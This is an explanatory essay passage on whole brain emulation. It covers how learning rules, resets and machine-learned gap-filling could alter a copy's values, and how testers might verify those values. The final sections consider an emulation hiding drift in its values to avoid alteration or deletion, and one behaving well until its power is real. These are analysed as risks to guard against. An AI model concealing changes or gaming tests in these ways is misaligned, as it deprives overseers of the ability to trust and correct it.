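Copying errors affect what an emulation wants when it first starts running. If it can learn, what it wants later also depends on how experience changes its synapses, and the rules for those changes are harder to copy than the synapses themselves.

### Learning from milliseconds to weeks

Engineers usually train an artificial neural network before using it, but a brain does both at once, because the activity that produces a thought also changes the brain's own network. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 LessWrong post, sorts these changes by timescale. Its author, who posts as djbinder, used the AI model Claude extensively for the writing and the rough cost estimates.

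A neuron responds to its inputs within milliseconds. Over hundreds of milliseconds to seconds, a recently active synapse may transmit more strongly or more weakly, then recover. Over minutes to hours, activity can cause lasting increases or decreases in a synapse's strength. Over days to weeks, neurons grow new synapses and lose old ones, which changes the connectome.

djbinder thinks the millisecond responses are probably tractable, because neuroscientists have tested the equations for decades. The slower processes depend on increasingly complicated molecular machinery, including gene activity and the production of new proteins, and neuroscientists understand them less well.

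To work out a learning rule, a researcher needs to see the same synapse before and after it changes. Electron microscopy and expansion microscopy show synapses in enough detail, but both destroy the tissue, so they can image each synapse only once. Methods that leave the brain alive are either too coarse to show synapses in that detail or unable to reach deep tissue. Researchers can measure neurons in a dish repeatedly, but only under artificial conditions. The resulting formulas reproduce how synapses respond to particular laboratory stimuli, and nobody knows whether they hold for brain activity in ordinary life. They also leave out sleep, stress and hormones, which all affect long-term learning.

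As one remedy, djbinder considers growing neurons of known types, stimulating them, and destroying them at set times to read their molecular state. A million such measurements might cost about $100 million, and a hundred million might cost $5–10 billion. Nobody knows how many a team would need. But the work might not need repeating for each source, because djbinder expects people to differ mostly in their wiring. Engineers might then calculate the remaining differences in learning rules from a person's genes.

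### The argument that a copy would diverge

djbinder argues that thinking is robust but learning is delicate. People who lose a lot of brain tissue can often still think and speak, whereas small chemical changes seem to affect learning and emotion. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules would therefore probably remain coherent but gradually diverge from its source, like someone who had taken a drug for years. It would be "recognizably similar but with altered learning, emotional regulation, and personality". It might also enter states that no biological brain can reach, with unpredictable results.

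The post supports this with three main examples: the COMT gene, SSRI antidepressants, and benzodiazepines, which doctors prescribe for anxiety and insomnia. The evidence is stronger for some of these examples than for others.

COMT is the weakest example. The gene encodes an enzyme that helps to clear dopamine from the front of the brain, and the post points to a common variant that alters a single amino acid. *Meta-analysis of the cognitive effects of the catechol O-methyl transferase gene Val108/158Met* (Barnett, Scoriels and Munafo, 2008) pooled studies of six measures of memory, reasoning and IQ, and found no association with the variant for most of them. The difference in IQ was 0.06 standard deviations, less than one point, and the effects shrank in later studies. Yet *Neural substrates of pleiotropic action of genetic variation in COMT* (2010), a meta-analysis of brain imaging, reports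 a large difference in prefrontal activity (0.73 standard deviations). If both results are right, brains can differ noticeably internally while performing almost identically, much as the simulated lobster circuits did.

The evidence on SSRIs is mixed. *A mechanistic account of serotonin's impact on mood* describes an experiment on 64 healthy volunteers in which the drugs made people process rewards more positively. *Personality change during depression treatment* describes a trial in which 120 people with depression took the SSRI paroxetine and 60 took a placebo. The paroxetine group reported larger changes in neuroticism and extraversion, even after the researchers allowed for improvement in their depression.

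A larger and longer trial, *Do antidepressants change our interpretations of facial emotions?* (McKenzie, Bone and colleagues, 2026), found no such effect on how people read emotions. It studied adults who had recovered from depression and had taken antidepressants, mostly SSRIs, for more than two years. Half continued and half switched gradually to a placebo without knowing it. Participants judged 45 images of faces as happy or sad. After 12 weeks, the average number of faces judged happy differed between the groups by about a quarter of a face, which is well within chance, and the result was similar after a year. By then only half of the participants were still following their assigned treatment, which weakens the later comparison. The drugs were still affecting participants, because 56% of those who stopped relapsed within the year, compared with 39% of those who continued.

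The evidence on benzodiazepines is more consistent. Crowe and Stranks (2017), in *The Residual Medium and Long-term Cognitive Effects of Benzodiazepine Use*, pooled 19 studies and found that long-term users performed worse on tests of recent memory, working memory and processing speed, among other abilities. Former users also showed deficits. Some of the difference may come from the anxiety or poor sleep that led people to take the drugs. A copy with a similar fault would learn less but would not necessarily want different things. Poor memory might even slow any change in its values.

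The dopamine agonists that make some patients gamble support the argument better than any of these examples, because they clearly change behaviour and the risk grows the longer patients take them. The evidence suggests that some chemical errors would alter a copy's character and many would barely matter. But drugs and gene variants act on living brains, which can partly compensate. An emulation with the wrong learning rules might compensate badly or not at all.

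### How a wrong reward could overwrite a value

A simple model shows how a small daily error could build up. Suppose that a number *v* represents how strongly a copy holds some value, and that each day's experience moves it a little towards *r*, the level that the copy's own reward signal supports:

new *v* = *v* + *a*(*r* − *v*)

If a share *a* of the remaining gap closes each day, then (1 − *a*)^*n* of the original gap remains after *n* days. With *a* = 0.01, about 37% remains after 100 days and about 5% after 300.

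The nurse scores +4 on sparing others from suffering, on a scale from −5 to +5. The scan gives her copy the same starting score, but the copy's steering circuits came from someone else and support only +1. As the copy learns, the reward signal from those circuits pulls its score down to about 2.1 after 100 days and 1.1 after 300. An emulation running at five times human speed, which djbinder thinks might be possible, would live through those 300 days in two months.

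Some of the model's results are more reassuring. The value stays put under a correct reward signal, however fast the copy learns, and ends up only slightly wrong if the signal is slightly wrong. A person's values can also help sustain themselves, because someone who cares about others may find kindness rewarding. Suppose nine-tenths of the reward reflects the copy's present compassion and one-tenth reflects the faulty circuit. The gap then closes at 0.1% a day, and the copied value takes about eight years to fall to 5%, instead of 300 days.

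All of this assumes that a value is a single number, that it tracks reward, that every day provides the same lesson, and that new learning erases old learning. Experiments on animal learning support some of these assumptions. In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner used the same kind of update to describe conditioning, in which an animal learns that one event predicts another. A rat fears a tone that has always come before a shock. When experimenters repeatedly play the tone without the shock, the fear fades, a process called extinction.

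But the fear often returns after a delay, or when the rat hears the tone in a different cage. So extinction seems to leave much of the original learning in place and add something that suppresses it. By analogy, the nurse's copy might still have her compassion in its synapses after its behaviour had changed. Engineers might be able to revive that compassion, or it might return unexpectedly.

Habits can also outlast the rewards that formed them. Rats that have pressed a lever for food many hundreds of times may keep pressing after researchers have made the food repellent by pairing it with illness, while rats with less training stop. Researchers have found this harder to reproduce in people. Even if the nurse's monthly donation persisted this way, the habit would preserve only her choice to donate, not the concern for children behind it.

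In other cases, values may change faster than the model predicts. The rats that suddenly craved salt approached a lever they had always avoided, without any gradual relearning. If a copy's steering circuits were wrong, some of its wants could change as soon as it was switched on.

Nobody has measured *a* for a human moral value, so the 300-day figure illustrates the mechanism but does not predict how long a copy's values would last.

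### Freezing or resetting the copy

The most direct way to keep learning from changing a copy's values is to prevent the copy from learning. According to a post by djbinder, most demonstrations and feasibility studies already assume a frozen emulation, meaning one that doesn't learn. Including learning is difficult mainly because nobody knows the right rules for lasting synaptic changes. Computing power is a smaller obstacle. The post estimates that these changes would roughly double the memory and computation an emulation needs, which is modest for a project of this size.

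A frozen copy of the nurse could probably answer a question about a case she might have faced, and engineers could ask an identical copy the same question a year later. But a frozen copy could not follow a long conversation, because it would forget the beginning once its brain activity changed. djbinder expects a frozen emulation to behave plausibly for only seconds or minutes. Its condition would be worse than ordinary amnesia, since people who cannot form new memories of events can usually still learn skills.

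Freezing an emulation also removes the adjustments that keep neurons' activity within a normal range, so errors from the scan would stay uncorrected. The emulation's activity might then drift even though its synapses could not.

Another option is to let the copy learn but regularly restore it to its original state. In the toy model with *a* = 0.01, a copy that is reset weekly never moves more than about 7% of the way from its original value to the one its reward signal supports. With a monthly reset, it could move up to 26% of the way. The copy could do a week's work between resets if its learning rules were good enough to keep it sane for that long.

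A copy that was reset each week could not build a friendship, finish a long project or learn from a mistake, except through notes left for its next run. Notes would bring back some of the risk, because a copy that had drifted by Friday would write the instructions for the one that started on Monday. A reset copy would also be unusually easy to manipulate. Someone who wanted money from the nurse's copy could try a different story each week until one worked, then use it every week. Resetting would not help with a fault that acted immediately, such as a reward signal that made the copy crave something from its first hour.

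Both methods also block good changes, such as the one the nurse's colleague brought about. The nurse's copy would lose that change at each weekly reset and would need to hear the colleague's argument again.

### How much people's values change

A copy whose values never changed would be unlike its source, because people's values change. Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 Dutch people, aged 16 to 84 at the start, for 12 years. They measured how well people kept their positions relative to one another on nine values, such as security, achievement and benevolence. The average correlation was 0.53 between surveys one year apart and 0.44 between surveys 12 years apart.

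Noise probably explains much of the gap between these correlations and 1, as in the shorter questionnaire retests. It should lower the one-year and 12-year correlations in the same proportion, so dividing the 12-year figure (0.44) by the one-year figure (0.53) gives a rough estimate of lasting stability, about 0.83. If values faded as in the toy model, this would correspond to an *a* of about 0.00005, roughly 1/200 of the rate in the example. At that rate, about 99% of a copied value would remain after 300 days.

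A copy's values would not necessarily be as stable as a person's. People's values may last because adults learn slowly, or because their rewards already agree with what they value. If a copy's reward signal were wrong, slow learning would still protect its values, but its rewards would no longer agree with them. The Dutch data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

People also differ widely in how much their values change. Leijen and colleagues compared each person's ranking of the nine values in 2008 and 2020. The average correlation was 0.61, but for a quarter of participants it was below 0.47, and at least one person's ranking almost reversed. The youngest generation averaged 0.48 and baby boomers 0.64. In *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues also found that values became more stable with age. They followed 270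 people who were 20 to 28 at the start, and the correlation rose from 0.69 over the first four years to 0.77 over the next four. A copy of a 20-year-old should therefore change its values more than a copy of a 60-year-old.

Some of the change has a typical direction. In *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023) analysed two German panels that ran for 18 and 26 years. All the values they studied changed up to age 40. As people got older, they tended to care more about others, security and tradition, and less about status and success.

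These studies measure what people say they value, and their stated values may change at a different rate from their behavior. Few other studies have followed adults for more than three years, according to *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*.

### Ordinary change and corruption

How much a copy's values change does not show whether something has gone wrong. A religious conversion can transform someone's values in a month without any fault in their brain, while a faulty reward signal might take years to make a copy slightly more selfish.

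The pattern of change in a copy's values might help show whether something has gone wrong. *The structure of intraindividual value change* reports four studies that followed people over time. When one value became more important to someone, compatible values tended to rise slightly and conflicting ones to fall. A copy that became much more eager for power and much more devoted to equality at the same time would therefore be unusual. But a reward signal that favoured power could produce a normal pattern, with ambition rising and concern for others falling, so this check would catch only some faults.

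A chemical cause doesn't by itself make a change corrupt, either. Someone who becomes calmer on paroxetine may be glad of it, and may have taken the drug for that reason. It seems to matter more whether the person would accept how the change came about. The nurse accepts that a good argument may change her mind, but she would object to an employer changing it through flattery.

The source's views before the scan are a better guide to whether a change in the copy's values is acceptable than the copy's approval afterwards, because a copy that had learned to love power would probably approve of having learned it. But people cannot anticipate every change they would welcome; few religious converts, for example, would have endorsed their new religion ten years earlier.

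The test of value fidelity should instead be whether the source would have changed in the same way after the same experiences. If years of flattery would have made the nurse vain, a faithful copy would become vain too, even if she would have disliked the prospect. Anyone worried about a powerful copy would also want to prevent this kind of change, but copying her learning rules perfectly would not prevent it.

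If the scan destroyed the source, engineers could compare the copy only with other people who had lived through something similar. The Dutch and German panels provide some data for that comparison, but only on people leading ordinary lives. They are little evidence of how anyone's values would change after a century of work, or after meeting a thousand copies of themselves.

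## What happens when missing detail is filled in by machine learning?

An emulation cannot run with blanks in its equations. If a scan misses a detail, such as the density of a receptor or the rule by which a synapse changes, engineers have to fill it in. They could train a machine-learning system to find a version that works, or use data from other people or animals. Either way, part of what the emulation wants would come from something other than its source.

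### Why some gaps will remain

The best guide to how a neuron behaves is a recording of its activity. Zanichelli and colleagues think that recordings of single cells across a whole human brain will probably stay "permanently out of reach". In animals, researchers add genes that make neurons light up as they fire. This is not currently an option in people, so researchers use electrodes instead. One team placed high-density probes in the brains of eight surgical patients and recorded 596 individual neurons in total, at most about 100 at a time, in sessions of 10 to 20 minutes. Inserting enough electrodes to cover the whole brain would cause too much damage. Functional MRI covers every region, but each cubic millimetre of the image combines the activity of tens of thousands of neurons.

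The survey's alternative is to predict how neurons behave from how they look. Researchers would start with worms or larval zebrafish, in which they can both map the wiring and molecules and record and stimulate the cells. They would train a model to predict a cell's electrical properties from features such as the size of its synapses, the distribution of its receptors and the shape of its branches. If the predictions held up, they would apply the model to scans of larger brains. As a precedent, Holler and colleagues found in 2021 that a synapse's size reliably predicts its strength in the mouse cortex. But Zanichelli and colleagues describe the general problem of predicting behavior from structure as unsolved.

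Rules learned from animals may not carry over to people. In one study, neurons in the macaque cortex received two to five times fewer synaptic inputs than similar neurons in mice. Neuroscientists don't have good figures for how many synapses each neuron has in different parts of the human brain, so a team might not notice if an estimate based on animals was badly wrong.

Still, researchers can check such a model's predictions against real synapses. Under some proposals, they would drop that check and require only that the finished copy behave correctly.

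### Lo-fi uploading

In May 2023, about thirty researchers met in Oxfordshire to discuss brain emulation and AI safety. According to Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), one working group proposed "Lo-Fi Mouse Uploads", at an estimated cost of $10 million. In a comment beneath *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, a member of the group explained that building a brain model from the bottom up looked far too complex and expensive. The member argued that if people only need a copy that functions like the original, engineers should aim directly for that.

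The method is a form of distillation. A mouse's behaviour indirectly reflects the structure of the brain that produced it, so a network trained to reproduce enough of the behaviour should recover some of the structure.

The team would first record a mouse's life with cameras and sensors placed around its enclosure and on the mouse itself. They would then build a virtual enclosure containing a virtual mouse, with an artificial neural network controlling its body. Software would adjust the network until the virtual mouse acted as the real one had. The simulator has to be differentiable, meaning the software can calculate how a small change to any connection would alter the virtual mouse's movements. What neuroscientists know about brains would guide the network's initial layout, but the comment says that, strictly speaking, the method requires "no neuroscience".

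The result would be a digital twin of one mouse. Next, the team would train a second network to predict a twin's settings from a brain scan, which would presumably take many mice. Finally, they would merge the two networks, so that engineers could build a copy from whatever mix of scans and recordings they had. The workshop's summary instead describes using the scan to check that the twin is equivalent to the living mouse. It also proposes giving a two-year-old mouse and its twin new tasks and comparing their reactions. The participants awarded their three small development grants to other projects.

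*Modular Brain AUNNs for Uploads*, by the writer Gwern Branwen, another member of the group, describes a modular version meant to cope with patchy brain data. (An AUNN is a kind of neural network Gwern had proposed earlier.) The wiring may come from one mouse, the electrical recordings from a second and the single-cell data from a third, while some regions have hardly any data from any animal.

Gwern would divide the brain into regions and give each its own module. One large network could serve as every module if its input included labels for the region and the individual. Each module would learn to reproduce the raw data from its region and would pass a compressed summary of its state to other modules. The modules would also train together on measurements of the whole brain or person, such as electroencephalography (EEG, which records electrical activity through the scalp), functional MRI,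 personality questionnaires and IQ scores. Whenever scientists managed to simulate a region realistically, that simulation could replace the region's learned module.

To copy a particular person, a team would train a general model on as many brains as possible, adjust it to fit that person's data, and then spend the remaining money scanning the regions where more detail would help most. Gwern expects less scanning to be needed as the general model improves, but admits to "furiously handwaving" about how training on the whole-brain measurements would work.

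This plan has the least data on the parts of the brain that matter most for values. EEG mainly picks up the outer layers of the cortex, because signals from deeper structures fade before they reach the scalp. Functional MRI reaches the hypothalamus, but at a resolution of three millimetres the whole structure fills only about 150 points of the image. Training could therefore set a person's steering circuits in many different ways and still fit the data equally well. A personality questionnaire would narrow the options, but it records only what the person says they are like.

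### A part that works and the part the person had

A 2026 essay that opposes brain emulation research argues that every gap filled by machine learning weakens the case for trusting the copy. People hope to trust an emulation because it inherits whatever makes its source humane. If a team lacks data on a component and trains a replacement until the whole brain performs well, the replacement will probably differ from the person's own component, because many others would perform well too. The copy gains an ability that did not come from the source, and nothing in the training ensured that this ability would serve the source's values.

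According to the essay, the available training signals make this worse. It is fairly easy to measure whether a system is useful, but much harder to measure whether it is good or works as a human would. Training the copy to imitate a person would not solve the problem, because language models already show that passable imitation is much easier than building a mechanism that generalizes as a human's does.

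The essay's example is a copy that matches a human over 30 seconds and then slowly diverges. Engineers might copy the nurse's fast electrical activity accurately but know little about her learning rules, so they train substitutes that learn as efficiently as real neurons do. In a short conversation the copy would be indistinguishable from her, since neither would have time to learn much. Over the following months it would pick up new hospital procedures as quickly as she would. But the engineers selected its learning rules for speed and accuracy, so the same experiences might leave it caring about different things than she does. According to the essay, such a copy would become a "gradually more alien general intelligence".

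Existing worm models are also accurate only for a short time, though for simpler reasons. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a 2024 project in which Simeon and colleagues trained several kinds of network on neural activity from 284 worms. The networks could predict a worm's activity for up to about 20 seconds, but their longer forecasts were poor. They had no information about what the worm was sensing, so even a perfect model of its neurons would eventually have made wrong predictions. This shows how a good short-term match can mislead, but it is not evidence about values.

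The essay reports no experiments, and its author disclaims expertise in neuroscience. Its argument applies most strongly to parts that engineers train to improve the whole copy's performance. It applies less to models that predict a synapse's strength from its size, because those are trained to match measurements of real synapses. The survey mostly recommends this second approach, although it allows that models with few biological assumptions might succeed in small animals.

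### Replies to the argument

One commenter on the essay suggested using copies that stay accurate only briefly, by running many short-lived snapshots of a person and combining their answers. The essayist asked in reply what a 30-second human would add to current AI systems, which can work on a problem for much longer. A brief run leaves little time for bad learning rules to alter the person's values, but a machine-learned substitute elsewhere in the brain could distort even the first answer.

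Another commenter suggests practising on flies, mice and small primates before attempting a person. Because brains share an evolutionary history, this work could show early whether a given protein matters, and ordinary researchers could test whether an emulated mouse behaved like a mouse. This seems a good way to learn which details engineers must measure and which they can safely estimate, though we would learn more about hunger and parental care than about the nurse's considered principles.

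A cheaper experiment could test the essay's argument directly. Another project proposed in Foresight Institute's workshop summary would remove information from an artificial neural network, imitating what a brain scan misses, and then use machine learning to restore the network's abilities. The researchers would still have the original network, so they could check whether the repaired one behaved like it in situations the repair had not covered. The proposed timeline is one to six months or more.

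Byrnes also replied to the essay, accepting much of its case but finding it too general, because the result depends on what exactly a project learns about the brain. He would fill the gaps by working out what the missing parts do. In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, he imagines an emulation written as readable code, with recognisable parts such as a value function. The scan would supply what one particular person had learned, including their beliefs and desires. If engineers knew what a molecule did in a given circuit, they could judge what they would lose by leaving it out, or look for a simpler substitute. A commenter on the post objected that any such abstraction could miss subtle behaviour, and trusted only a simulation built up from the physical details.

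Byrnes's approach would be slow in the steering circuits, the part of the brain that supplies innate drives. In his reply to the essay, he estimates that these circuits contain a few thousand distinctive groups of neurons and that specialists carefully characterise about ten a year, so the work would take centuries at that rate. He wants detailed wiring maps partly to show which groups to study first. A team in a hurry would be tempted to train substitutes for the groups it hadn't studied.

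### Different mechanisms that fit the same data

Even honest training on the source's own behaviour may not recover the source's motives, because different motives can produce the same behaviour. Philosophers and statisticians call this underdetermination. Suppose that the amount the nurse gives depends on how badly children need help and on how many people are watching:

gift = *a* × need + *b* × audience

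For the nurse, *a* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.1, so she gives almost entirely out of concern. But in all the team's recordings, need and audience rise and fall together. If the two are always equal, any *a* and *b* that add up to 1 fit the recordings perfectly. A standard training method that starts with *a* and *b* at zero will raise them equally and stop when each reaches 0.5. When need is 1 and nobody is watching, the nurse then gives 0.9 while her copy gives 0.5.

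A thousand more recordings of the same kind would not help, but a record of one private donation would settle the matter. The nurse knows about the cameras, though, so the team may never record how she acts when she thinks she is alone.

A brain has vastly more unknowns than this equation. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate of 164 trillion synapses in the human neocortex. Determining the strength of each one separately from a person's behaviour would take about 65,000 independent measurements per second over an 80-year life (about 2.5 billion seconds). A team would not need to recover them all, because synapses follow regularities that reduce the number of unknowns, and many could change without affecting what the person does. But it would need to recover the ones that affect choices the person has not yet faced.

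The Fudan team's model of 86 billion neurons shows that a model can fit brain scans well with little knowledge of the wiring. The researchers tuned it to match functional MRI scans. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, its simulated blood-flow signals then correlated with the real ones at above 0.98 in its input regions and 0.75 across the cortex. It also predicted people's emotional ratings of images, with a correlation of 0.655. But the team had extrapolated nearly all the connections between individual neurons, and many other wirings could presumably have matched the scans about as well.

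Interventions can rule out some of the alternatives. Cowley and colleagues (described in the same survey) filmed 459 pairs of courting fruit flies. In different groups of males, they silenced one of 23 types of neuron that carry visual information to the central brain. They built a network with one unit for each type and, when training on flies with a silenced type, switched off the matching unit. The network therefore had to reproduce the changes in behaviour caused by silencing each type, as well as normal courtship. Although it trained only on behaviour, its units' activity correlated at 0.35 with recordings from real neurons, so the method recovered part of the mechanism but left much unexplained.

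No one can do this to a human volunteer, because magnetic stimulation through the skull affects large populations of cells, and researchers can manipulate single human neurons only in tissue that surgeons have removed. In Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's artificial networks, recordings from a few neurons were enough to resolve much of the ambiguity. The same might work for a source with implanted electrodes, if the recordings cover the right situations.

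### Borrowing from other people

Engineers could fill a missing part with typical human values instead of training it for performance. At the Foresight workshop, Roman Bauer of the University of Surrey proposed tuning a standard "blueprint" brain until it matched data from one individual. *Modular Brain AUNNs for Uploads* gives a reason to expect this to work. People have almost identical genomes and learn about the same world, so a general model might already contain most of what any one brain shares with the rest.

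Filling gaps with human averages has a safety advantage, because the borrowed values come from people. If the nurse's receptor levels are unknown, the human average is more likely to support something like compassion than a setting an algorithm chose to make the copy learn faster. The copy could well be a decent person, though somewhat different from the nurse.

Suppose the source scores +4 on sparing others from suffering and the average person scores +2. If three-quarters of whatever determines that score comes from her scan and a quarter from the average, and the contributions add, her copy scores 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 2 = 3.5. A copy built only from averages would score 2. The same procedure would make a copy of an unusually cruel person kinder than its source. But a project that hoped for a trustworthy emulation would presumably choose a source with exceptional integrity, and averaging would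 weaken that trait in the copy.

Contributions may not simply add, either. A circuit might work only if the strengths of two connections multiply to 12. If one person has strengths of 2 and 6 and another has 6 and 2, both circuits work. But the average strengths are 4 and 4, which multiply to 16, so the average circuit fails even though it resembles both people's. The lobster models, in which very different settings produced the same rhythm, suggest that real circuits may often be like this. A team would do better to borrow a whole circuit from one donor than to average each of its parts, though the copy would then have that donor's quirks in place of the source's.

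### Copies made from a person's words

Language-model copies of individuals are an extreme case of gap-filling. The developers supply an interview or a set of survey answers, and a model trained on other people's text fills in the rest. These simulations contain no part of the person's brain, but they show how much of someone a general model can reconstruct from a small sample of what they say.

Park and colleagues' simulations closed about two-thirds of the gap between the accuracy of a generic guess about people's attitudes and the consistency of people's own answers. The digital twins tested in 2026 had an accuracy within about ten percentage points of the rate at which people repeated their own earlier answers, though a generic guess might achieve much of that accuracy.

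A person's stated opinions are the easiest part to reconstruct, because the interview contains many of them and a model can learn from other people which opinions tend to go together. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* doubts that even emulations would reveal much about human values that researchers could not learn more cheaply from people and language models. Even if that is true of values in general, a language model is a poor guide to what one individual will do when acting on their values means giving something up. In Park and colleagues' games for real money, the simulations predicted people's choices no better than a generic guess.

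## Could anyone verify that an emulation's values are intact?

A copy with machine-made parts may act like its source in every recorded situation but differently in others, and the field has no agreed way to check its values before people trust it. In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, Jeffrey Brown, an MIT doctoral student who builds AI tools for mapping brains, says there is no scientific consensus on what counts as "good enough". He worries that people could hand over their agency to a digital model that is not really them.

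### Tests of activity and tests of behaviour

In *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, Linssen and Koene (2025) propose comparing a person and their copy on a large set of standardised tests. They call the degree of match "fidelity". The copy should match even where the person scores poorly, so a copy of someone with dyslexia should also have dyslexia.

Some of the tests compare the copy's neural activity with that of a living brain. They measure how often neurons fire, how long they pause between spikes, which fire together, and how the whole network responds to a stimulus. No single measure is enough to compare two systems this complicated, so Linssen and Koene would combine many measures into a score. Such tests can reveal technical faults, such as neurons firing in artificial unison because the simulation advances in time steps that are too long.

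An emulation can't be expected to match its source perfectly, because a living brain never responds in exactly the same way twice. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, Sandberg and Bostrom suggested tolerating any deviation smaller than this natural variation, or "noise floor". In ZAPBench, one of the field's most advanced benchmarks, a model receives 10 seconds of recorded activity from a larval zebrafish and has to predict the next 30 seconds for more than 70,000 neurons. Its score is the average error per neuron.

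Both standards could miss a change in values. An error of 1% in every neuron might be well below the noise floor, but if all the errors had the same cause, they would add up instead of cancelling out. An average over 70,000 neurons can also hide large errors in a small group. If a model's errors were ten times as large in 70 neurons as in all the others, its average error would be only 0.9% higher than if those 70 matched the rest. In the simulated fly that learned to avoid a harmless odour, the fault was in 105 of 172,433 cells.

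Linssen and Koene's behavioural tests come largely from clinical psychology. The copy might have to find its way through a maze, remember a sequence of letters, put pegs in a board or retell a story. Other tests would be personal, such as recalling private memories or using the source's professional skills.

Very few of these tests concern values. Linssen and Koene mention tests of social understanding and helpfulness in a single sentence without naming any, though they do name two questionnaires about mystical and spiritual experience. This is partly because the tests are meant to help people decide how much biological detail is worth including. But a copy with the same damage as EVR, the accountant whose life fell apart after brain surgery although his intelligence remained superior, might do well on most of them.

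Linssen and Koene regard even a comprehensive set of tests as "necessary, but not sufficient". Nobody has settled which tests a copy must take, which of them measure the same thing, or what score is high enough. They expect the answers to keep changing as science and social norms change.

### A short battery for values

A set of tests aimed at values could be much shorter. This one is an illustration, and nobody has tried it.

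| What to test | How | What it might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Choices | Decisions that cost real money or effort, some of them in private | A copy that is generous only when someone is watching |
| Feelings | Heart rate and sweating, real in the source and simulated in the copy, during films of people in pain or danger | A copy that defends kindness without feeling any |
| Principles | An interview about unfamiliar moral cases, with follow-up questions about reasons | A lost or altered conviction |
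| Response to persuasion | A sound argument, flattery and a bribe, spread over several weeks | A copy that is easier to corrupt |
| Behaviour under stress | The same kinds of choice when hungry, exhausted or frightened | Differences that stay hidden in ordinary conditions |
| Impressions of relatives | Long, unscripted conversations, followed by ratings of honesty and compassion | Changes that the copy has not noticed |

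The source would take these tests at least twice before the scan, so that testers could score each kind of value with the fidelity index. The copy would need new questions of the same kind and difficulty, because it would remember how its source had answered the old ones. The choices would also have to make the copy give up something real, such as money that would otherwise go to its source's family. A frozen emulation could not take the persuasion test.

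### Why the comparison might mislead

The scan destroys the original brain, so testers could compare the emulation only with what they had recorded beforehand. If someone thought of a better question a year later, they would have no answer from the original person to compare with the emulation's.

The nurse's record would also be hard to compare with her copy's, because she would have faced most dilemmas only once. Suppose testers run the copy 1,000 times on the same dilemma and it accepts a bribe in 30% of the runs. The nurse faced a similar dilemma once and refused. A person exactly like the copy would also have refused 70% of the time, so her refusal is very little evidence of a difference. Pooling many dilemmas gives stronger evidence. If the copy accepts 30% of the time on each of 200 unrelated temptations, a matching source should have accepted about 60 of them, give or take six or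 seven. If the nurse accepted only 40, her copy is almost certainly more corruptible than she was, though testers couldn't tell which temptations account for the difference.

Linssen and Koene expect that leaving the body to become an emulation could also change someone's personality, needs, desires and goals. An emulation needs no food or pension, and its existence depends on somebody's computers, so it might reasonably care less about money and more about computer security. The nurse might have changed in the same way even after a perfect upload, so the difference may not be a copying error.

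Linssen and Koene propose testing the copy right after the upload, before experience can change its outlook. This would help separate copying errors from later drift. But a copy that had just woken up inside a computer might be terrified or elated, and either could affect its choices. Testers could postpone the shock by placing the copy in a simulated hospital where it believed it was still human. That would mean deceiving it, which the nurse may not have agreed to before the scan.

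The simplest check is to ask the copy whether it has changed. It might notice some changes, for example if it remembered crying over a patient and now felt nothing. But it would judge the change by its present values, so a copy whose compassion had faded might conclude that its source had been sentimental. A copy might also notice no change, like the Parkinson's patients who did not report compulsions that their relatives reported.

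A copy that did notice a difference in its values might hide it, because it would know that engineers could respond to a bad result by altering or deleting the copy. Linssen and Koene point out that psychologists can design tests to detect exaggeration and inconsistent answers. But a copy would remember its source's opinions, and if it recited them accurately, its answers would be as consistent as its source's.

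Behavior in staged situations is harder to fake, but it is informative only if the situation offers a real choice. A test of honesty, for example, is useless if the copy has nothing to gain by lying. The Carboncopies Foundation made a similar criticism of the virtual fly that Eon Systems released in March 2026. It said the fly's surroundings may have been so simple that only one action was correct at each moment, such as grooming when dusty, in which case Eon's video could not show whether the brain model was deciding anything. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) calls the fly "very much a work-in-progress".

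The most important choices are the hardest to recreate in a test. To learn whether the nurse's copy would abuse control of a hospital, testers would have to give it control of one, or of a very convincing imitation. The nurse never ran a hospital, so they would have no record of her behaviour in that role to compare with the copy's. A copy that suspected a test could also behave well until it was confident that its power was real.

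This suspicion might also be useful. All of an emulation's sensations come from a computer, so it may never be certain that a situation is real, and a copy that always suspects a test always has a reason to behave well. But the copy would lose that reason if it saw something that testers could not have faked, or became so powerful that nobody could punish it. Good behavior that comes from caution also isn't evidence that the copy has kept the nurse's compassion.

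### What a perfect record would prove

Suppose that testers overcome these problems and run 3,000 realistic tests of whether the copy will betray a patient for personal gain. It never does. If the copy has a probability *p* of failing each test, and the tests are independent, its chance of a perfect record is (1 − *p*)^3,000. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is compatible with the results at 95% confidence:

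*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/3,000) ≈ 3 / 3,000 = 0.1%

A failure rate of 0.1% would matter more in an emulation than in a human nurse, because the emulation's owner could run many copies of it. Most employers would be very happy with a nurse who gave in to one temptation in a thousand, but a thousand copies that each faced 100 temptations a day would commit 100 betrayals a day between them. The true rate might be far lower, or zero, but 3,000 tests are too few to show that.

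To be 95% confident that an emulation would average no more than one betrayal a day, testers would need to run about 300,000 tests without a failure. To be equally confident of no more than one a year, they would need about 110 million.

Independence is also hard to achieve. If testers wrote 30 scenarios and reworded each one 100 times, and the copy's choice depended only on the scenario, they would in effect have run 30 tests rather than 3,000. The highest failure rate compatible with their results would then be 9.5% instead of 0.1%. Even that figure would apply only to situations like the ones they tested.

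Failures would probably also come in clusters. Unlike a thousand human nurses, a thousand copies of one nurse would all have the same weaknesses, so a lie that persuaded one copy would probably persuade most of the others. An average of 100 betrayals a day could therefore mean a month with none, followed by 3,000 at once.

The copy needs more testing than the nurse herself. She has probably faced far fewer than 3,000 serious temptations, but people who trust her can also draw on a lifetime's experience of other people, whose brains work in much the same way as hers. That experience is a good guide to the copy only if the copying was accurate, which is what the testers are trying to find out.

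### Why a copy is easier to examine than a person

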